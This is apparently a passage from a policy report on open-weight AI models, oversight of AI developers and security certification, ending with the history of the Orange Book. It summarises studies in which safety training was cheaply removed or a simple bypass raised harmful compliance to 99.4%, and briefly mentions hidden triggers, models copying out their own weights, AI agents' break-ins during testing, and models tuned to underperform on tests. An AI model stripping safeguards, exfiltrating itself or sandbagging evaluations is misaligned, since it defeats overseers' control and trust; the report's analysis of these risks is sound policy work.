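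Results are also easier to repeat when researchers have the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that providers cannot change or retire an open-weight model that somebody is already using. If a provider withdraws a hosted model, results about that model may become impossible to check. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that some research on models' inner workings needs direct access to the weights. Some of them work for Z.ai, which has an interest in the argument, but they concede that nobody can repeat a model's training from the weights alone.

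Researchers with confidential data have a further reason to want the weights, which let them run a model locally. The CMS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, compared open and closed models for an assistant that answers questions about its operations. *Archi* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model scored below GPT-5.5 but matched GPT-5.3, which was about four months old. For CMS, the lower cost and greater privacy of a local model may be worth that delay.

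The last reason is independence. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that software defenders cannot safely leave cost, access, auditability and autonomy to a few frontier providers.

However, downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about three trillion weights. At one byte each, they take three terabytes, so a laboratory would need at least 22 AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Fleming and colleagues count frontier-scale computing among the things no single physics group can afford. For such a group, open weights are useful mainly if a university or national laboratory runs the model for everyone.

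### Why some agencies and armed forces agree

Privacy and independence matter at least as much to governments as to universities. A welfare agency that runs an open-weight model can keep its case files in house and stay on a tested version for as long as it likes. Government researchers need weights too. AISI says some of its work on model transparency depends on them.

An open-weight model would let armed forces avoid much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Like any local copy, it keeps working if its user and its maker disagree. If the maker publishes the weights of a new version for everyone, it also cannot withhold that version from one customer, although the user may have to wait for somebody to publish a better model.

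There is little public evidence of how armed forces use open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this. If the allegations are true, a licence does little to stop a foreign army, and the independence that open weights give one army is also available to hostile ones.

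Developers are also divided on whether to publish weights. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon publish the weights of leading models, while Anthropic keeps its own closed. OpenAI sells closed models but released an open-weight series, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Anyone drafting a shared standard therefore cannot assume that companies want secrecy and universities want openness.

### How cheaply people can remove safeguards

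The main objection to releasing the weights is that release is permanent. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that safety tests also lose much of their value, because they cover the model the company released and not the versions other people make from it.

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a leading open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. Early studies like this one used models far weaker than today's, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that refusals learned in training can be easy to remove, but they did not establish how much harm the altered models could do.

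Tests in 2025 and 2026 covered much more capable models:

- Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how well it would resist tampering. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the larger model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed frontier model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, which made the release less of a step than the score suggests.
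- *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined published defences that should make safeguards hard to remove. Well-known methods that earlier studies had not tried against these defences got past them.
- In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. CAISI had left the safeguards in place, so the result is a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.
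- In November 2026 Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. With a simple bypass, the figure rose to as much as 99.4%.

The last figure measures willingness, but the damage also depends on what the model knows, so some developers now try to leave dangerous knowledge out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. This made the model over ten times more resistant to later learning that material than models that received only protective training after their initial training.

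Filtering may work less well for hacking, because a model can draw on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding data, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The model still did about as well as a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot had promised only to avoid extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", and on this evidence it kept that promise. Nobody outside the company can say how much better the model would have been at hacking with the missing data.

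*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights is the wrong focus, because closed models have the same weakness if providers let customers retrain them. It cites a 2024 study that compromised the safety training of models, including the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, for under $0.20. Closed models are therefore not inherently safe, but Toh and Jain note that a provider can detect such retraining and revoke access, whereas a copy of an open model whose safety training has been removed can circulate indefinitely.

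A better counter-argument, from Tse and colleagues, is that the largest models need so much computing power and skill that the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced groups. These requirements do limit misuse, but they may not keep doing so. One skilled group can publish an altered copy that others can run on rented hardware. Smaller models are also improving. In August 2025 the research institute Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

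Defenders benefit from open weights too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its intruder. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos replies that such benefits are overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test that supports his view, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped.

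### How far behind open-weight models are

If open-weight models were years behind, researchers would have to choose between studying old technology and persuading a company to give them access. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made the newest overall estimate of the gap on 3 December. He took the best open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

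The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so estimates made on the day of a release understate how far open models usually lag. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, used the length of tasks models can complete to estimate a gap of 4.4 months. For hacking, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's July range, and in December AISI judged that the gap had broadly held.

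The difference may be larger in real work than on public tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was about six months behind and probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. On a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 got 91% and the closed Mythos Preview got 93%, but on CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, they got 42% and 80%. The science test may be too easy to separate the two models, but a buyer who looked only at that result would expect far too much of GLM-5.2.

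A gap of three to seven months between open and closed models weakens the case for giving universities closed weights. Many academic projects take longer than that, so by the time they finish, open-weight models have often roughly caught up with the closed models they could have studied. A finding about how language models store facts should rarely depend on the last few months of progress. Researchers still need access to a closed model when their question is about that particular model, such as whether Claude contains a hidden trigger.

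Users who avoid Chinese models have to wait longer. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the best closed models, 84 days further than Kimi. An American agency that wants both independence and a domestic supplier must therefore use a model about six months behind the best closed ones.

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a new closed model finds 600 flaws in a hospital records system, and the system's maker can repair 100 a month. The maker can fix them all if it takes seven months for an open-weight model to be able to find the same flaws, but 300 will remain if it takes only three. The gap also limits how much the public benefits when a developer guards its weights. If other companies will soon publish an equally dangerous model, preventing theft gives defenders only months. It gives them much longer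 if open-weight developers hold back the same ability. The first open-weight model with a given dangerous ability therefore deserves the most scrutiny, since later ones add less risk.

### Guarded access as a compromise

Guarded access would let researchers examine a closed model without taking a copy of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean rooms", which are isolated environments where outsiders can analyse sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

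Developers already give selected outsiders more access than the public gets. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their outer layer of safeguards, though the refusals built in during training remained. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to place a few independent evaluators inside their companies. But no developer seems to run a guarded facility that university researchers in general can apply to use, so there is little direct experience of how well one would work for them.

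Tse and colleagues say that some safety research requires access to weights and internal patterns that interfaces alone do not provide. A clean room could provide that access, but the owner would choose its visitors and might turn away its harshest critics. A second team could repeat an experiment only if the owner admitted it too. Security rules like those in the SL5 draft would also slow every experiment.

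A clean room is a compromise for people who study models. Users who want open weights for privacy or independence would still need a copy, for example a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines or a navy that wants a model no supplier can withdraw.

Researchers could test whether guarded access is enough, without exposing any secret weights, by asking new teams to reproduce 40 published findings about open-weight models with each kind of access. If teams reproduced 15 findings with queries alone, 32 with a deeper interface and 39 in a clean room, most of the research would need only the deeper interface, and the clean room would add seven findings. If teams in the clean room reproduced only 20, universities would have strong evidence that they need the weights.

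A harder trial would be to hide a trigger in each of ten copies of an open-weight model and ask the teams to find them. Armed forces would also want to know the result, because ordinary testing cannot rule out hidden triggers. Both trials should record how long each team waited for admission and whether the host delayed or blocked any of its results. Even if researchers can reproduce 39 findings in a clean room, it is a poor substitute for open weights if the host can stop them from publishing another that embarrasses it.

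## Who checks that the requirements are met

A customer can write strict security requirements into a contract and still not know whether the supplier meets them. Someone has to inspect the supplier, and there are several ways to arrange that.

| Who checks | Example | Who has reason to prefer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | A defence contractor scores its own systems | Small suppliers and universities, because it costs least | The company gains from a good score |
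| An assessor whom the company pays | FedRAMP and SOC 2 | Civilian agencies and business customers, because many of them can reuse one result | The company chooses its own judge |
| An outside evaluator working inside the company | METR at Anthropic | Frontier developers, because they can agree the scope and protect their secrets | The company has to consent |
| A government tester | Classified tests of hacking ability | Armed forces and intelligence agencies, because their staff can read the results | Most other users cannot read them |
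| An inspector with legal powers | The European Commission | People with no contract, such as the public and independent researchers | The law may not reach everything |

Users tend to want light checks on themselves and thorough checks on their suppliers. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes how universities' technology staff asked the Pentagon for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance experts. The same universities want wide access and freedom to publish when they study a company's model. Armed forces can test the most sensitive systems themselves, but they also buy from many thousands of small firms. In 2026 the Pentagon had to decide whether outsiders could check all these firms.

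### The Pentagon's certification programme

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to make contractors prove that they meet security requirements, after years in which the government mostly took their word for it. Below its top level, CMMC adds no new security requirements. Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information have had to follow NIST's standard for protecting it since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

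In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation of the security standard, which has 110 requirements. If the ten were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of such contractors were in violation. The result is weaker evidence of how serious the failures were, since missing a single requirement counts as a violation.

*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes three CMMC levels. The Pentagon's *About CMMC* explains which parts of them still apply during the suspension.

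| Level | Information | Security requirements | Check as designed | Check during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company assesses itself every year | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company | The company assesses itself every three years |
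| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors every three years | None under CMMC |

At Levels 1 and 2 a company must also affirm every year that it still complies. The outside assessors are private firms, and each must pass a government assessment at Level 2 before it may assess anyone else. This gives some protection against incompetent assessors but less against lenient ones, who may attract more customers than strict ones.

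The programme has moved slowly. The Pentagon announced it in 2019, simplified it in 2021 after contractors complained, completed the main rule in October 2024 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to start on 10 November 2026, and the programme would have covered all relevant contracts from November 2028.

### What it costs a small firm

The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The US Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance much higher, at up to $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 without one (SBA, 2026).

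The two estimates measure different things. The Pentagon assumed that contractors already met the standard, as they were supposed to, and left out the cost of new systems and security staff. CSIS notes that some critics confuse the cost of the check with the larger cost of being secure. By the SBA's figures, a firm that assesses itself still pays about two thirds of the total. It saves around $205,000 by dropping the outside check, and can save the rest only by neglecting requirements that still apply.

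Even so, these are large sums for a small firm. For a machine shop with annual sales of $3 million, the SBA's higher figure is a fifth of that. A firm seeking its first defence contract has to spend the money before it wins any work, while established competitors may already comply. Large contractors have also demanded Level 2 from subcontractors that handle no controlled information, in case the contractors need to share some with them later. The Pentagon could reduce the cost of these demands without weakening checks on firms that do hold such information.

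There was also a shortage of assessors. GAO counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, while the SBA expected the second phase to affect more than 120,000 small businesses. If all of those businesses needed an outside assessment every three years, that would mean 40,000 assessments a year. The 633 assessors would complete about 10,500 a year if they worked in teams of three and each team finished one a week for 50 weeks. But the real gap was smaller than officials implied, because the SBA's total includes firms that could have assessed themselves.

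GAO had warned about the shortage in March. Pentagon officials told GAO's auditors that the department could waive the assessments if necessary, and GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. It is also unclear how many firms were ready. In *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, Poireault (2026) reported in August that contractors' self-assessment scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted them. In *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, Kovacs (2026) described a similar pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell security products or services and so benefit when contractors worry, but contractors have little reason to invent doubts about their own scores.

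### The suspension and the review

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase, including the move to outside assessments. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), said "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also cited the lack of assessors. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that she put the cost to small and medium-sized businesses at more than $7 billion a year and did not rule out cancelling the programme.

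Contractors must still meet the same security requirements and assess themselves, and the government checks some of them. Small Business Administration head Kelly Loeffler argued that this was the right balance even with the new risks from AI (*Kelly Loeffler defends defense contractor cyber deregulation amid AI risks*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

Whether spot-checks can replace routine assessments depends on how often they happen and how much a firm caught cheating would lose. Suppose a firm can save $200,000 over three years by ignoring some requirements. If the government inspects one firm in 50 each year, the chance of an inspection over the three years is about 6%, so the penalty has to exceed about $3.4 million for cheating to lose money on average. The machine shop with sales of $3 million could not pay that. If the government inspects one firm in ten each year, a penalty of about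 $740,000 is enough. The Pentagon would therefore need many more than a token few inspections, but far fewer than one for every firm.

A task force had 60 days to review the CMMC programme. Its members came from the Pentagon, the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). It asked companies which requirements cost the most for the least benefit. The SBA Office of Advocacy noted that it also asked how to make better use of "self-attestation", in which a company vouches for its own compliance.

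By September it had received more than 1,100 responses. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes Davies as saying that more than half supported the pause. That is weak evidence that the pause was wise, because the respondents were largely the people who pay for the checks. Assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, defended its market-based approach as "the converse of bureaucracy" but supported cutting duplicate paperwork. The Cyber AB also has an obvious interest in the programme, but Davies conceded that the assessors' question still needed an answer.

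Her best criticism was that an assessment measures security at only one moment. She wanted continuous checks that covered factory machinery as well as data. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems. These steps suggest that the programme is more likely to be repaired than cancelled.

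CSIS expects some form of the programme to survive and proposes loans or grants to help small firms with the initial cost. Such funding is a better solution than relying on self-assessment, because stolen weapons data is just as harmful when the supplier is small and short of money.

### Would the same programme work for AI?

The question matters beyond small factories because Congress told the Pentagon to draw on CMMC when it writes the AI security framework required by section 1513. CMMC's focus on controlled unclassified information leaves a large gap, because the definition GAO quotes excludes information in a company's own systems that the company neither received from the government nor created for it. That exclusion usually covers the weights of a commercial model, so a developer could earn a certificate for protecting the Pentagon's documents while keeping its most valuable weights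 on a poorly guarded server.

Assessments can also lag behind changes in standards and models. NIST published a new version of the underlying standard in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the old one. Officials told GAO that updating assessors' training and exams after a rule change could take up to a year. A developer that releases a model every four months would release nine during one three-year certificate. An assessor can reasonably check door locks and staff screening every few years, but somebody has to test each new model and review any change in who can access the weights.

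But the two arguments that stopped CMMC are much weaker for frontier developers. There are few such developers, so a shortage of assessors should be easier to fix, and $600,000 is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The Pentagon could sensibly require outside checks of its largest AI suppliers while it decides what to do about machine shops.

### What the Senate bills would add

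The October bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would cover those large suppliers and exempt small firms through a $100 million threshold. The Pentagon would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the reporting rules. Besides thefts and access to the weights, companies would have to report suspected sabotage, past evasions of safeguards and actions their models had taken without a prompt, according to Vincent.

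The bill relies mainly on companies to certify their own information, which they would have to do every 90 days, or about 12 times during the life of one CMMC certificate. Such frequent certification suits a product that changes quickly. It also gives the Pentagon a written statement to use against a company that lied.

It does much less about a company that is honestly mistaken. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a theft starts when the company discovers it. If a foreign state copies the weights in March and the company notices two years later, the company can send eight certificates that look accurate in between without missing a deadline. Banks and Gillibrand could close part of this gap by letting government testers try to break in.

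Gillibrand alone introduced a separate bill, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. It also deals with theft of weights, and counts a model's attempt to copy out its own weights as an incident. But much of it concerns how the Pentagon checks itself. Before the military used AI for purposes such as lethal targeting, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system had passed realistic tests and a legal review, and that there was a fallback if it failed. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress 15 days before first using a new category of such AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. S. 4656 would therefore also help Congress enforce control requirements on the Pentagon, whereas the October bill would mostly help the Pentagon enforce security requirements on suppliers.

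The Senate referred S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee, and the October bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them, alone or as part of another law, before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Government tests without a licence

President Trump took a voluntary approach to the most capable models in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

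The agencies must also offer developers a voluntary arrangement, which works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a covered one.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

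The 30 days therefore come before the early release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order states that it does not authorise a licence or any other compulsory approval for new models.

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set this up. The order does not require them to publish the threshold, the results or the names of participating developers, so it gives outsiders no way to find out whether a particular model went through the process.

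The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) points out that the arrangement may miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to join, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a tempting target. The order calls for protection against leaks and insiders but leaves the details to the agencies.

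A test of this kind measures how much damage a model could do, which helps a developer choose between SL3 and SL5. Even a perfect test would not show whether the developer has reached either level. To find that out, someone would have to inspect the company's buildings, staff and networks.

Developers may also wonder how voluntary the arrangement is. The Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic only ten days after Trump signed this order, which neither authorised nor prevented that step. A developer that shows the government an unusually capable model may get help protecting it, or may get an order that takes it off the market. That risk gives developers a reason to share less. More of them would probably take part if the government promised not to restrict a model on the basis of a voluntary test without a hearing.

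### Evaluators inside companies and inspectors from outside

In autumn 2026 two developers made their own agreements to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

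Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation from their makers, restrict the models' access to the European market and fine the makers, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act also requires makers of the most powerful models to protect the models and the buildings and machines they run on.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI | European Commission |
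|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company | Law |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | What falls within each agreed scope | What the law lets the Commission demand |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | They publish independently | The Commission decides, within its duty to protect trade secrets |
| Company's influence on the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | No agreed right to edit |
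| What they can do about a failure | Report it | Report it | Restrict the model or fine the company |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only tell people what it found. METR's terms are not typical even at Anthropic, which gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

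Publishing an evaluation report can still be effective, because business customers and agencies may leave a supplier after a bad one. Redactions and delays therefore need monitoring. If a model leads the market for four months and its report is published three months late, customers have one month to use it. An evaluator can limit the damage from redactions by marking each one and stating whether it changes the conclusion.

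The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

However, the Commission may know less about what goes on inside a company. Six people who work there every week can overhear a complaint about a shared password, whereas an official in Brussels has to know what to ask for. The law may also limit what the Commission can examine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by AI agents during testing. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. If they are right, embedded evaluators could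 watch the most dangerous stage of a model's life cycle, but the Commission would have to wait until the model was on sale.

The two kinds of check would work best together, because an embedded evaluator is more likely to notice a problem and the Commission can make the company fix it. For them to work together, the evaluator must be free to report a serious finding to a regulator without first asking the company.

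### When the results are secret

Unlike most other checks, classified tests produce results that only people with the right clearance can read. An Army officer with that clearance can read the result of an NSA test before choosing a model, but the benefits office, the hospital and the university may have nobody who can. The developer may also be unable to use the result fully, since it cannot share classified findings with customers or staff who lack clearances. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide whether to share them.

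There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A realistic test of hacking may use software flaws that the NSA knows about and the software's makers do not, and publishing it would reveal those flaws to criminals. A developer that had the questions could also tune its model to them, perhaps so that it does badly and stays below the threshold. These reasons apply more weakly to the results.

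A hospital told only that a model is "below the threshold" can't tell how likely the model is to be dangerous, though, because that depends partly on how often the test misses dangerous models. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models can carry out serious attacks and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 18 of the 20, 82 models come out below the threshold and two of them, or about 2%, are dangerous. If it catches only ten, 90 models come out below the threshold and ten of them, or about 11%, are dangerous.

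The NSA could publish a good deal without giving away a single question:

- which version of the model it tested, and when;
- whether the model reached the threshold;
- how often the test missed a dangerous ability in trials on models that were known to have it;
- whether the tested model had its safeguards on.

If the NSA published that a model had reached the threshold, thieves would learn which weights to steal. This added risk is probably small for a model the public can already use, since thieves can try it themselves. If the model is still in development, the NSA could wait until its release to publish.

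Users would still have to trust figures from the NSA, which may want to use a model for spying as well as defend against it. NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service. One remedy is a small panel of outside experts with security clearances, who would read the full results and publish only whether they agreed with the summary. Another is to compare the secret tests with open ones. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already publish results on models' hacking ability. If the secret and open tests ranked ten models in nearly the same order, a university could rely on the open test for most purposes. If the rankings differed sharply, users would know that the public results were missing something, even if nobody could tell them what it was.

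## What earlier shared computer security standards achieved

Governments began checking commercial computer products against published security standards in the 1980s. Banks, agencies and armed forces bought many of the same products, so this history is evidence on whether one standard can serve users with different goals.

In the 1970s the Pentagon paid contractors to develop secure computers for it. Late in the decade it decided to grade the security of commercial products instead, hoping manufacturers would build what it needed if businesses wanted the same thing. It published its grading criteria in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book for their orange cover. A centre at the National Security Agency did the grading.

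### How the Pentagon graded products

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* gave each product one grade, which covered both its security features and the evidence that they worked. The reissued version (1985) called for manufacturers to build trustworthy products "with particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data". *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) counts the evaluations at each grade, and some products were evaluated several times.

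| Class | What it added to the class below | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a log of each person's actions | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, and rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the rules, and a search for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
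| A1 | Mathematical methods to verify the design | 4 |

The rules from B1 upwards came from a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Air Force in 1973. Each file has a level, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and may also belong to categories such as "nuclear". Each running program also has a level and categories, which cannot exceed its user's clearance.

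- **No reading up:** a program can read a file only if its level is at least as high as the file's and it has all the file's categories.
- **No writing down:** a program can write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's and the file has all the program's categories.

Suppose an officer with a Secret clearance opens a Secret convoy schedule in a text editor. A spy with no clearance has hidden code in the editor, and the code tries to copy the schedule into an Unclassified file that the spy can read. The first rule doesn't help, because the officer is allowed to read the schedule. The second rule blocks the copy, even though the officer doesn't know about the code.

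The same secrecy rules would let an Unclassified program write to the Secret schedule, because that moves information upwards. The program could not read the departure time, but it might be able to change it. Ordinary file permissions could prevent this.

### Why businesses wanted something else

Landwehr (1981) predicted in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* that private companies and civilian agencies would need their own security models. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, proposed one in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that security research had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' main concern, keeping their records correct.

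Their model uses bookkeeping practices that are centuries old. Staff can change important records only through approved programs, which keep the records consistent. For example, a program that transfers $100 must subtract it from one account and add it to another, or change neither. Each employee may use only certain programs on certain records, and the company splits these permissions so that nobody can complete a sensitive transaction alone. The system logs every change, and separate checks compare the records with reality, for instance by counting the stock in a warehouse.

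Suppose a clerk invents a supplier and tries to pay it $40,000. All the payment records are classified Confidential, and the clerk is cleared to that level.

| What the clerk tries to do | Under the military rules | Under Clark and Wilson's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Order parts from the fake supplier | Allowed | Allowed, if ordering is the clerk's job |
| Record a delivery that never happened | Allowed | Refused, because only warehouse staff can confirm deliveries |
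| Authorise the payment | Allowed | Refused, because a third person must do it |

A clerk could make a fraudulent payment that loses a company $40,000 without breaking the military rules, as long as the clerk reads nothing above Confidential and writes nothing below it. The Pentagon's criteria also required a log, which might identify the clerk afterwards but would not stop the payment. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the clerk could make the payment only if two colleagues colluded or were careless.

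Clark and Wilson's rules protect the integrity of records but not their secrecy. An employee who is allowed to read next year's price list could copy it into a public file without making any record incorrect. Clark and Wilson therefore concluded that secrecy and integrity need separate mechanisms.

### Can one system do both?

In October 1987, 38 researchers, designers and security managers met at a workshop to test this argument. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, record that the participants came to see the two approaches as compatible. The military criteria mainly protect the operating system, while Clark and Wilson's rules mainly protect the application that runs on it, such as payment software, so a company could use both.

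The workshop also dropped the word "commercial" from its description of the model, because any organisation may need correct records. An army that pays suppliers can lose money to the same fraud as a company, and a company planning a secret merger needs to keep information confidential, as an intelligence agency does. The two models protect against different harms, and most large organisations face both kinds.

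Other researchers tried to adapt the military's secrecy rules to protect integrity. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba had reversed those rules so that unreliable data could not flow into more reliable files. In *Security Policies*, Anderson, Stajano and Lee point out that if a system uses the same labels for secrecy and integrity, information can flow neither up nor down, which is probably not very useful. Separate labels avoid this problem.

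But integrity labels alone would not catch the clerk, a trusted employee entering data in the right file. In *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, written for the Pentagon's evaluation centre, Williams (1992) notes that Biba's approach controls who may change data but not how they change it. Williams also describes closing part of this gap by letting only certain partly trusted programs cross between levels. Those programs can then be the only route to the payment records.

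Clark and Wilson were therefore right that the two goals need different rules, but they probably overstated the need for separate mechanisms, because one operating system can enforce both sets of rules. The company still has to check its payment program and decide who orders, who receives and who pays. A military secrecy grade doesn't show whether the company has done so.

The evaluation centre gave no credit for Clark and Wilson's features, arguing that nobody had yet written a formal model of them. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), an expert report on American computer security, found this inconsistent, because the criteria required a formal model only from class B2 upwards. Most of the rated systems that businesses used were below B2. A manufacturer could therefore spend heavily on protecting a bank's records and get the same grade as a rival that had not.

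### Why few customers wanted the higher grades

The evaluation centre expected manufacturers to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then build the more secure systems it really wanted. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled a high-security product that year because too few customers wanted it.

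Businesses had no use for the secrecy rules, and the armed forces often found them impractical. Lipner cites a Navy experiment in which a message system based on the rules was almost unusable. Anderson and colleagues explain that a program that reads a secret file can no longer write to ordinary ones, so much existing software stops working. They also describe a £500 million stores system for Britain's Royal Air Force, designed to handle both jet fuel and nuclear bombs at different levels of secrecy. Requirements kept changing, and after the Cold War nearly all the remaining secret information turned out to be static, so the air force put it on a CD and locked it in a safe.

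Manufacturers also found the grades hard to predict. A draft of the criteria had named an IBM security product as a candidate for C2, but evaluators gave it C1 in 1984, apparently because new files could contain data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the system too much. In 1988 an entry in the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Although the published criteria required little design documentation for C2 and B1 products, evaluators began to demand detailed design documents, so some manufacturers produced documents that only the evaluators used.

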